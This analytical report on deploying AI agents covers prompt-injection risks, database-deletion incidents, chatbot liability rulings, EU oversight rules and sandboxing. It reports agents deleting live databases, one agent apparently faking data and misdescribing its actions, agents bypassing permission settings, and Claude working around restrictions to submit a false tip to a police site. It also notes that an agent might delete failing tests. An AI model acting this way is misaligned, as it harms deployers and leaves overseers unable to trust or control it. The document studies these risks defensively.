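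Developers can make prompt injection harder by training models to prioritise the developers' instructions, marking which parts of the text are data, and scanning for suspicious content. David C considers blocking known phrases unreliable, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways, and he advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether. He recommends limits outside the model and asks designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker directly controls the agent's tools. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may not have a good use for a language model.

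Data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send information out. For example, an assistant that manages a lawyer's email can read confidential contracts, receive messages from strangers and reply to them. A stranger might therefore write a message that gets the assistant to send him a contract.

Removing any one of the three prevents this theft. Without access to the contracts, the assistant can't leak them. If it reads only messages from colleagues, the stranger can't give it instructions. If it can't send anything out, it may still follow the stranger's instructions, but the contract won't reach the stranger. Outgoing channels are easy to overlook because even a request for a web page passes information to whoever runs the site. Even without an outgoing channel, an assistant could still do damage if it can delete files or make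 payments.

These restrictions remove much of what makes the assistant useful. David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, the shop's agent could look up a customer's order while reading his complaint, but it couldn't open other customers' records or issue a refund that the shop hadn't already authorised. An agent that constantly deals with outsiders would have few privileges, however competent it was.

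In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance on AI agents jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. TechInformed reports that the agencies warn against giving AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks. The guidance, as published by ASD's ACSC, the Australian agency, also suggests considering alternatives to AI agents for repetitive work, such as dropping processes of little value.

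A low success rate for attacks offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent ones has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, just as small errors add up over a 100-step job. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. Ordinary errors don't adapt in this way, so an agent's success rate in normal use is a poor guide to how it would fare against an attacker. David C recommends logging what agents do, because a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting.

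### What incidents can prove

One well-documented incident proves that a failure is possible and can show how it happened, but working out how often such failures happen also requires the number of comparable runs. The three deletions described above would be a rate of about one in 3,300 if agents had done 10,000 similar maintenance jobs on live databases, and one in ten million if they had done 30 million. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists incomplete denominators among the typical weaknesses of companies' own reports on their agents. The small share of irreversible actions in Anthropic's records isn't a failure rate either, since most irreversible actions are probably intended.

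A company can use its own clean runs to estimate an upper limit on an agent's failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a company with n clean runs can be roughly 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. After a thousand clean runs, it can rule out only rates above about 0.3%, and a rate just below that may still be too high if one failure could erase the company's records. To rule out rates above one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 clean runs, and it would have to start counting again if it changed the model or widened the agent's permissions.

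The number of failures is uncertain too. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, but a company that restores a table from a backup has no reason to tell anyone. Even a company's own staff may disagree about which failures to count. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site and app in early 2026. An internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

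Incident collections can also get details wrong. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin recovered the data. It also says that the agent invented data to hide the deletion, but in The Register's account, Lemkin was complaining about fake data before he discovered the deletion.

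The agents' own accounts of these incidents are also weak evidence. Replit's agent said it had panicked, and Crane's listed the principles it had violated. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can give misleading accounts of their behaviour, including reasons that didn't drive their actions. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data still existed, so there is little reason to trust its explanation for deleting it. Logs of commands and permissions are more reliable.

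### How human operators compare

People also delete live databases by mistake. In January 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab was trying to repair a backup server late at night and deleted the data on the main server instead. GitLab lost about six hours of its users' data because its backup methods had failed. The engineer had full access to both servers and confused them, much as Crane's agent confused test data with live data.

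Amazon says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the December interruption. It also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it hasn't published the counts needed to check this. The Financial Times notes that neither of the incidents it reported was nearly as severe as a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which took many companies' websites and apps offline.

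Abdelwahab argues that a person who types a command knows why, understands what "production" means and stops to ask for help after a mistake, whereas an agent works from its own interpretation of the task and tends to keep going. But people can also misunderstand what they are deleting, as GitLab's engineer and Grigorev did. Abdelwahab had an interest in emphasising the agent's part in the incident, because his company had been criticised for its own.

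People and agents differ more clearly in the safeguards they meet. On Railway's website, a person who deleted a storage volume had 48 hours to change their mind. Crane's agent used an interface meant for software, which carried out deletions immediately. Railway had assumed that any program using this interface was following a script someone had written deliberately. Other services probably make the same assumption, so an agent may bypass protections that would slow down a careless employee.

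Companies don't usually let one employee make risky changes to live systems alone either. The AWS engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. An agent under the same rule may prepare a change in seconds, but it still has to wait for a person to review it.

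## Who is liable for what an agent does

In the database deletions described above, much of the damage fell on the companies that ran the agents. When an agent misleads or harms a customer instead, the customer may want compensation. In the few cases that courts have decided, the deployer (the organisation that put the system to work) has usually lost.

Suppose a shop's AI agent tells a customer she has 60 days to return a sofa, when the policy allows 30. She returns it after 50 days and the shop refuses a refund. She can't sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person, and she probably has no contract with the company that built the model. She dealt with the shop, which decided what its agent could tell her. If an employee had given her the same wrong answer, the shop would generally be responsible. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents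 the same way, as agents of whoever deploys them.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But its answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it didn't accept claims after travel.

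Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund within a week. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this argument in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of the airline's position, though Schneier on Security attributes it to the airline. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the page the chatbot linked to, and that the terms of its tariff protected the airline.

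Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that reasonably relying on the statement caused Moffatt a loss. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. Rivers saw no difference between a chatbot and an ordinary web page, since both were part of Air Canada's website, and no reason for a customer to check one part of the site against another. He also accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for the full fare. The tariff argument failed because Air Canada never produced the relevant terms.

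To set the damages, Rivers worked out that the two tickets would have cost 979.48 Canadian dollars at the bereavement fare, including taxes and charges. He subtracted this from the price paid and awarded the difference, $650.88. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. (The two ticket prices listed in the decision add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so the award seems to be slightly too low.)

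The decision carries little legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it didn't come from a court, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal academic Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care, but he had no information about how the chatbot worked or how the airline had tested it. A company with good evidence of testing might do better. Because Air Canada didn't produce its tariff, the decision also doesn't settle whether a company can protect itself through its terms with customers.

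### Later cases

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result in May 2026. A chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, which offers beauty treatments, had falsely said that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, as Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains.

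Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, and that the website texts used to train it contained no such claim. The court answered that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for it. After a consumer group complained, the company had added an instruction and a keyword filter, and the false answers had stopped. On this reasoning, a deployer that could have restricted its agent can't avoid responsibility by choosing not to.

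The consumer group asked for an injunction rather than damages. Aesthetify now faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each culpable repetition. The judgment may be overturned, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable, without proof of carelessness, for what chatbots on their websites say. The law firm found no US court decision in a similar case. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes another German ruling, from June 2026, that held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the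 summaries themselves. Google both built and deployed that system, so the ruling doesn't show how to divide liability between a deployer and its vendor.

All of these cases are about false statements, but the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) is about an agent's actions. Perplexity's web browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar California law. A lower court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued, but the appeals court cancelled that order in August.

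The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The Ninth Circuit judges considered Perplexity's assistant a tool, not a person, and concluded that the customer had used it to access Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent back instructions, but never connected to Amazon directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the ruling may give AI developers some protection. By the same logic, a company that sends a vendor's agent to another firm's website might itself be treated as having accessed that firm's computers.

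The Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to "access" on the facts before it, and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, such as a negligence claim. No customer in the case had complained that the assistant bought the wrong thing. The judges noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for an agent's actions. Companies may have settled claims over agents' actions privately, but deployers still have to guess how a court would treat a mistaken payment or deletion.

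### The EU's rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The article doesn't generally require them to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising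 faces in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

A fully autonomous agent would probably fall short of the EU AI Act's human oversight requirements, because an off switch doesn't let anyone override a single decision. Adding an approval button wouldn't necessarily be enough. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) also makes deployers responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support. Giving a clerk two seconds for each decision would be hard to defend under that standard.

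Most of the agents discussed so far would fall outside the rule. The stand-alone category covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that screens job applicants could fall under it, but one that refunds lamps or edits code normally wouldn't. The 2026 regulation also narrows the term "safety component" for AI in regulated products, which no longer includes systems that only provide automation, convenience or help for users.

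High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Teams often replace the model inside an agent, which may end the exemption if it counts as a significant design change.

The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the postponement doesn't affect the transparency duties for AI systems that deal directly with people. Those duties help customers know that they are talking to a machine, but they don't require an employee to oversee it.

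### California's ban on blaming the AI

California took a different approach with AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026. Under the law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers practically any agent.

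The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains the concern behind the law. Courts often ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the harm, and AI systems can behave in ways that neither their developers nor their deployers foresee. Without the law, a company might have benefited from giving its agent more freedom, because it could then have blamed the agent.

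Part of that argument may survive, because the law as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The shop in the sofa example couldn't argue that its agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have predicted the answer, or that the vendor was partly to blame. Courts will have to decide when an argument about foreseeability becomes the forbidden one about autonomy.

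AB 316 doesn't require a human check or give customers new grounds to sue. A customer still has to prove her claim, and the law applies whether or not an employee approved every message. The law creates only an indirect incentive for human checks, because a careful check may help a company show that it took reasonable care. It has no effect when an agent damages only its deployer's own records and nobody sues.

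### Contracts and insurance

A deployer that has compensated a customer may try to recover the money from its vendor. According to a blog post by Alex Goryachev, a standard vendor contract limits damages to 12 months of fees. Under that limit, a company that pays $100,000 a year for an agent and loses $2 million through the vendor's fault would recover at most 5% of its loss. L in the formula for when review is worthwhile would fall only from $2 million to $1.9 million. The limit would matter much less for a wrong refund, because the loss is smaller than the fees.

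Goryachev also describes a March 2026 insurance report by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, with MIT and Testudo. It found that older policies weren't designed for AI failures such as invented answers and bad automated decisions. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover a claim, unlike one with an AI exclusion. This uncertainty is itself a problem, because a company may not learn whether it is covered until after an accident. Goryachev quotes no contract or policy, so his post is weak evidence of what deployers have signed.

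There is better evidence that contracts deal with privacy. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data, and interviewed teams had agreements that barred model providers from training on their users' data. Such terms protect a patient's records from one kind of misuse, but they don't compensate her for a wrong decision about her treatment.

### How much the law explains

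Fear of liability does not seem to be the main reason builders limit their agents. Only 17% of the builders surveyed by Pan and colleagues ranked compliance as their top challenge and 3% ranked governance, well behind technical performance. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) also names reliability, security and trustworthiness as the barriers to adopting agents, although it focuses on technical research.

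These answers may understate the law's influence, because companies can settle legal questions before engineers start work. Suppose an insurer's lawyers reject an agent that would decide claims alone, and the insurer instead builds one that drafts decisions for employees. The engineers would struggle with the quality of the drafts and rank technical performance first. The rejected agent wouldn't appear in any survey of deployed agents.

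Some of the interviews fit this reading. In five of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the security and compliance requirements of existing systems limited what the agent could do or where the team could use it. Agents that served outsiders had especially tight restrictions, such as fixed sequences of actions and mandatory approval at critical steps. But the researchers attribute those restrictions to trust and economic consequences, including but not limited to legal liability, and they don't report any project that lawyers stopped.

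The law's influence also seems to vary with how much an error can cost a company and how often the company has to pay. Suppose an airline's chatbot gets 2% of its answers wrong, and an employee could check each answer for $5 and catch 80% of the errors. If every misled customer recovered $812, as Moffatt did, checking would prevent about $13 of loss per answer, more than the check costs. If only one in ten recovered that amount, it would prevent only $1.30. A 250,000-euro fine like the one Aesthetify risks would justify the check even if only one error in 500 led to it.

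Liability therefore probably matters most where a single mistake can be very expensive or where a regulator or consumer group is watching. It explains much less about agents that work inside a company. ExxonMobil would have reason to limit its drilling systems even if nobody could sue, because it would bear the losses itself. Coding agents have gained autonomy while the law has become stricter. Claude Code switched away from default approvals seven months after California barred companies from blaming an autonomous AI.

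## Why a sandbox allows an agent to run unattended

Small error rates, slow checks, broad permissions and liability become serious problems when an agent's mistakes affect real records or real people. A sandbox prevents this, so a team can leave the agent alone for hours. The clearest example is the code-converting agent mentioned earlier, the only one in 20 case studies that was free to explore.

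### The Spark migration agent

Pan and colleagues list this agent as case C09. It moves code to a new version of Spark, a program that spreads the processing of large amounts of data over many computers. Companies use Spark for jobs such as adding up each night's sales. After an upgrade, some old jobs stop working or give different results. In Spark 4.0, for instance, a job that tries to turn the text "n/a" into a number stops with an error by default, where earlier versions returned an empty value. A large company may have thousands of jobs, and somebody has to find and fix the ones that break.

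According to Pan and colleagues, C09 explores without constraints, but only in a sandbox, and an automated pipeline rigorously tests its code. An appendix also describes a code migration agent without giving its case number. This is almost certainly C09, the only migration agent on their list. The agent generates and tests changes in a mirrored copy, and its code is merged (added to the version everyone uses) only after software has verified it.

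In general engineering practice, an agent's migration of code to a new version of Spark begins with software that copies the code, along with the data or a sample of it. The agent edits the copied code, runs it on the new version and reads any error message. It then tries another edit, or the software resets the copy and the agent starts again. Once the job runs, the software compares its output with the old version's output on the same data. If the two match, the new code can go forward for merging. The software then deletes the copy and anything left from the failed attempts.

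The agent with the most freedom in the study ran on an openly available model, not one of the strongest. Its team had so much code to convert that a commercial model would have cost too much, so they adapted the open model and ran it on processors the company already owned. Of the 20 teams, 17 used closed commercial models. One case can't establish a rule, but the sandbox probably did more than the model to make the team willing to let the agent explore. That fits Feng and colleagues' view that developers choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

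### Three properties that make it safe enough

A team can leave an agent unattended in a sandbox because it can undo anything the agent does, it can easily test the results, and the agent's actions don't affect anyone outside the team. If any of these conditions is missing, someone has to watch the agent more closely.

Resetting a copy usually takes minutes, so if an agent deletes every table in it, the team loses little more than the work done since the last reset. The reset fails if the agent also deletes the saved version, as happened with Grigorev's backups. Undoing a mistake also doesn't teach the agent to avoid it, so an agent with a bad plan may repeat the mistake after every reset.

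An agent can use test results to decide what to change. Pan and colleagues name two cases where compiling the code and running tests gave quick feedback, the Spark agent and an agent that speeds up database queries. A rewritten query is easy to check because software can run the old and new queries on the same data and compare their results and running times. A migration is also easy to check, because the old version's output can be used as the correct answer.

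The insurance agent described earlier has no such answers to compare its drafts with. Its team could give it a perfect copy of the patient records and let it discard any draft, but the copy would not show whether an insurer will accept the request. A clinician would still have to read the drafts, even if the agent could write a hundred of them overnight.

An isolated agent can't contact anyone outside the sandbox, which matters because nobody can undo an email that a customer has already read. Isolation also limits the damage from prompt injection. If data copied into the sandbox includes a malicious instruction, the agent may follow it but can't send anything out. The instruction could still influence the code the agent writes, which is one reason to inspect whatever leaves the sandbox.

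### Why the check moves to the exit

In a sandbox, a review can prevent only a small loss, so by the formula given earlier, checking each action isn't worth its cost. An agent with a 99% success rate per step completes the 100-step job from earlier in 37% of attempts. If the job is a migration, each attempt uses 50 cents of computing, and an engineer who costs 60 dollars an hour needs half an hour to check all 100 actions, the check costs 30 dollars. A failed attempt wastes only 50 cents, so even a perfect reviewer would save an average of just 32 cents per attempt.

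Letting the agent fail and try again is much cheaper. It needs 2.7 attempts on average, which together cost about $1.40 in computing. If the attempts are independent, it has a 90% chance of succeeding within five and 99% within ten. Compounding errors make long runs on live systems risky, but when the agent can start over, they mostly waste computing time. Real attempts aren't fully independent, though, and retries don't help with a task the agent always fails.

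Retries also take time, but most of the agents in the study could have spared it. In 15 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the agent could work in the background, and some teams ran batches of requests hourly or overnight. Voice agents are an exception, because a caller won't wait while the agent tries a sentence five times. For most of the others, the obstacle was probably the lack of a quick test.

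When work leaves the sandbox, a mistake can again do serious damage, and the tests won't catch every mistake. Suppose they catch 95% of faulty attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts at the migration above, about 370 are correct and pass. The other 630 are faulty, but about 32 of them also pass. So about 8% of the changes that leave the sandbox are wrong.

A harder job makes this much worse. If the agent gets a migration right in only 5% of attempts, 1,000 attempts produce 50 correct changes that pass and about 48 faulty ones that also pass, so nearly half of the changes that leave the sandbox are wrong. Most failures would end the job if the agent had only one attempt, but with unlimited retries it keeps going until a change passes, whether or not it is correct. A change that passed on the fortieth attempt therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passed on the first. The agent must also be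 unable to edit the tests, because otherwise it could pass by deleting the ones that fail.

The team can then use the formula to decide which finished changes a person should read. If 8% of changes are wrong, and an engineer spends 30 dollars of time on each change and catches 40% of the errors, review saves money when an error would cost more than about 940 dollars. An engineer should probably read a change to the job that calculates customers' bills, but not one to a job that feeds a rarely used internal chart. Reading one finished change costs 30 dollars, while checking every action in every attempt would cost about 82 dollars per migration and prevent almost no loss.

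### Weaker forms of isolation

Most teams don't give their agent a full copy of the live system. Pan and colleagues describe four ways the interviewed teams limited what their agents could do. The last two columns of the table below apply each one to the online shop's refund agent.

| Form of isolation | Teams | What the refund agent could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | 6 | Look up the order and recommend a refund, which an employee pays | The employee follows a bad recommendation |
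| Sandboxed or simulated environment | 3 | Make payments in a copy of the payment system | The real system behaves differently from the copy |
| Wrapped tools | 1 | Call a function that refunds one order to the card that paid for it | The agent refunds the wrong order |
| Permissions copied from the user | 1 | Anything that the employee using it could do | Any mistake that the employee could make |

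The counts add up to 11, but they may overlap. Pan and colleagues mention both read-only access and wrapped tools under case C16, which covers diagnosing faults in live services. Some of their case numbers cover several similar agents, though, so the two safeguards may belong to different agents.

Read-only access protects the live system from changes about as well as a copy does, but it stops the agent from testing its ideas. An agent investigating a crashed service might propose restarting it with more memory. With read-only access, it has to wait for an engineer to test the fix. In a copy, it could try twenty fixes by itself. This may explain why the only agent that planned freely had a sandbox, even though twice as many teams used read-only access.

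A wrapped tool is a function that developers put between the agent and a live system. The agent can call the function but can't see or change its code. The protection depends on what the developers let the function do. A function that only refunds an order to the original card can't send money to a stranger, but one that can delete any customer's account leaves those accounts as exposed as direct access to the database would.

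Copying the user's permissions provides the least isolation, because most employees can change live records. Pan and colleagues report that the team using this method also had trouble enforcing it, because agents could get around the settings when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. For example, if an employee isn't allowed to open a salary file but the agent's search tool can read every file, the agent might quote the salaries in its answer.

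Some of the interviewed teams released their agents only to employees at first. This limits who uses an agent but not what it can change, so it isn't technical isolation. In the database deletions described earlier, people were using the agents on their own companies' systems. Internal release also can't explain how most of the interviewed teams managed their risks, because 15 of the 20 agents served other companies. Even those agents typically supported experts, who checked the output before anyone relied on it.

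### Isolation in coding agents

A coding agent that runs on a programmer's own computer needs a different kind of boundary, because the programmer wants it to change real files. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, describes a sandbox that sets limits in advance so that the user doesn't have to approve each command. The operating system enforces these limits, so they don't depend on a model correctly judging whether a command is safe.

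According to Anthropic, commands in the sandbox can by default change files only in the agent's working folder, though they can read almost everything on the computer. They can connect only to approved servers. Anthropic considers both limits necessary. If the agent had free access to the internet, an attacker could trick it into sending out the user's private keys. If it could change any file, it might alter the system to gain that access.

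The PocketOS deletion shows why the network limit matters. That agent, which ran in a different product, found a powerful token in an unrelated file. Under the default limits described above, an agent could probably have read the token but couldn't have used it unless the hosting company's server was on the approved list. A programmer who deploys software through that company might well have approved the server.

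Claude Code's sandbox has other gaps. The user chooses a sandbox mode with a command, so someone who never does this probably works without the sandbox. The sandbox also covers only the commands the agent runs. Anthropic says that isolating the rest of a session, including connections to outside services, requires running the whole program in a container or something similar. An agent whose commands are sandboxed might therefore still change a customer's record through a connected service.

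This kind of sandbox limits where the agent can act, but it doesn't back up the files there. If the agent deletes the only version of a file in the working folder, the file is gone. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so they can easily restore deleted code, but they may not do the same for photographs or contracts. Anthropic says the sandbox leads to "drastically fewer" requests for permission. That makes longer unattended runs practical, though the programmer still has to review the result before using it.

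### What a copy lacks

Success in a sandbox may not carry over to the live system, because a copy leaves things out. To save time and money, a team may copy only a sample of its data. Suppose 20 of a company's 10 million orders contain a date in an old format that breaks the agent's new version of a job. A random 1% sample has an 82% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the agent's code would pass every test and then fail the first time it runs on the live data.

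Using all the data would solve this problem but not others. Last month's orders don't include a product the company started selling yesterday. A job that runs well alone may run out of memory when forty others run beside it. Another department's software may depend on a column the agent removed. A full copy also puts customers' private information in the sandbox, which makes an accidental connection to the outside more serious.

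Engineers can reduce the gap between the sandbox and live use by running the new version beside the old one on current data and comparing the results without using the new version's output. They can also move a small share of the live work to the new version and keep the old one ready. Both methods let engineers undo mistakes during the first days of live use, when unusual cases are most likely to appear, and neither requires anyone to watch the agent.

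People are much harder to copy. A team can simulate customers with another AI model or replay old conversations, but a recorded customer can't react to a reply she never received. If a shop's agent offers a voucher instead of a refund, the copy can't show whether the real customer would accept it, complain or stop buying from the shop.

A sandbox is also most useful when people can use the agent's output outside it. Code that a migration agent writes in a sandbox works just as well outside it if the sandbox accurately copies the real system. But a payment that a refund agent makes in a sandbox doesn't reach a customer. The shop can use the sandbox to test how often the agent chooses the right amount, but the agent or an employee still has to make the real payment.

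### Test environments with internet access

A test environment isn't a sandbox if the agent can reach the open internet from it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

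In one incident, on 18 July, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never forwarded to the police. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October, almost twelve weeks later. In a real sandbox, Anthropic could have overlooked the same mistake for that long without affecting the police.

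Anthropic notified the agencies involved and began changing how it trains Claude. It had already disconnected some of its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations from the internet, and it then disconnected all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring stop this behaviour, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Europa Press adds that OpenAI paused training one of its most capable models after similar incidents.

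Many of Claude's tasks were ambiguous or impossible to complete, and in most of the reported cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The same persistence is valuable in a migration sandbox, where an agent that keeps trying after twenty failures may still find the fix, but on a live website each new attempt can affect somebody. A team therefore can't assume that an agent that behaved well in a sandbox is ready for live access, because persistence that looked harmless in isolation may cause harm on a live system.

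Disconnecting the evaluations from the internet makes them safer but less realistic, and it is hard for a developer to make a test both safe and realistic. An agent that will later book flights or fill in forms has to deal with real websites, which change often and behave unpredictably. Without the internet, Anthropic has to test Claude on copies of websites, which, like any copy, don't fully match the originals.

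### Whether automated release counts as autonomy in production

Suppose a migration agent works all night, its code passes the tests, and the pipeline merges the code without anyone reading it. The agent is in production because people use its work. It also planned freely, without human approval or review. If the code calculates customers' bills, a mistake will affect outsiders. This case then appears to meet all three conditions of the combination claimed to be rare.

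One could reasonably object that the agent never acted on the live system and could not release its own work. Developers had decided in advance which tests the code must pass, and software enforced that requirement. The agent planned freely inside the sandbox, but the process for releasing its work was as fixed as any structured workflow.

How much autonomy the agent has depends on what the tests check. If they compare the new job's output with the old job's on all the company's data, the agent can choose how to write the code but has almost no freedom over what the code produces. If they check only that the code runs, the agent could change every customer's bill and still pass. The agent would then appear supervised, but the company would have given it something close to full autonomy in production, with a short delay before each change takes effect.

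About a quarter of organisations in VentureBeat's August survey let some low-risk agents put changes into production without human review. Their answers don't show how demanding their tests are, so some may have handed over very little control and others a great deal.

Even the Spark agent, the freest in the study, may have had an engineer read its code before anyone used it. Pan and colleagues report that software had to verify the code before it was merged, but they also include the agent among the cases where incomplete tests led teams to rely on expert review while they built better ones. They don't say whether the experts read every change before it was merged or only judged samples during development.

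## Agents that deal with customers without approval

Customer service agents are the strongest evidence against the claim that agents seldom plan freely, act without a human check and affect outsiders all at once. They usually answer customers without an employee approving each reply. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, about 40% of deployed agents mainly served outside customers, so agents that affect outsiders without a human check could be quite common.

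### Why nobody approves each reply

Approving every reply takes too many people when an agent has many users. About a quarter of the surveyed agents served from tens of thousands to more than a million people a day. If an agent sends 20,000 replies a day and an employee needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the company needs about 21 full-time employees just for approvals.

Live conversation also leaves no time for a supervisor to approve every sentence. Two of the 20 case studies involved voice agents, whose builders said the hardest problem was replying as fast as a person would.

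The 40%, about 27 of the 67 agents whose builders answered the question, still overstates how many agents deal with the public alone. An outside customer may be a professional who checks the agent's work, as a clinician can with the insurance agent. Another agent in the study helps sales staff look after customers, so an employee is between the agent and the public. The survey doesn't separate agents like these from agents that talk to the public directly.

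### How limits replace approval

A company that can't approve each reply can restrict in advance what the agent can do. Pan and colleagues found that agents serving outsiders could search only document collections chosen by their builders. These agents also tended to have the longest written instructions, some over 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 English words), because builders kept adding rules and exceptions.

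One team that needed fast replies prepared a database of request types and the actions for each. When a request comes in, software finds the most similar type in the database and runs the actions prepared for it, so the agent does almost no planning during the conversation.

The online shop could limit its refund agent to discussing orders, deliveries and returns, and have it answer from policy pages that an employee has approved. Before the agent opens an order, the customer would have to enter a code that the shop emails to the address on that order. The agent would have four tools, which look up an order, send a return label, refund an order to the card that paid for it, and transfer the customer to an employee. The refund tool would pay at most 50 euros per order and 2,000 euros a day.

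Two customers write to a shop at two in the morning. One received a broken 38-euro lamp, and the other received a torn 640-euro sofa and also wants the shop to pay for the day of work she missed while waiting for it.

| Limit | Broken lamp | Torn sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | A return, so the agent continues | The return is allowed, but lost wages are not one of its topics |
| Identity check | The customer enters the code | The customer enters the code |
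| Approved documents | The policy promises a refund for goods that arrive damaged | The policy covers the sofa but doesn't mention lost wages |
| Actions | The refund tool can pay the original card | No tool pays compensation |
| Cap | 38 euros is under the cap | The refund tool refuses to pay 640 euros |
| Outcome | The agent pays and confirms within a minute | The agent collects photographs and transfers the case, and an employee decides in the morning |

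The shop might choose a cap of about 50 euros based on the formula for when review is worth its cost. Suppose the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, and an employee who costs 30 euros an hour needs two minutes to check one and catches 80% of the errors. Each check costs 1 euro, so it saves money only on refunds above 62.50 euros. Checking the lamp refund would waste money, but checking the sofa refund would prevent about 10 euros of loss on average. Because of the daily cap, even an attacker who took complete control of the agent could get no more than 2,000 euros a day out of the refund tool.

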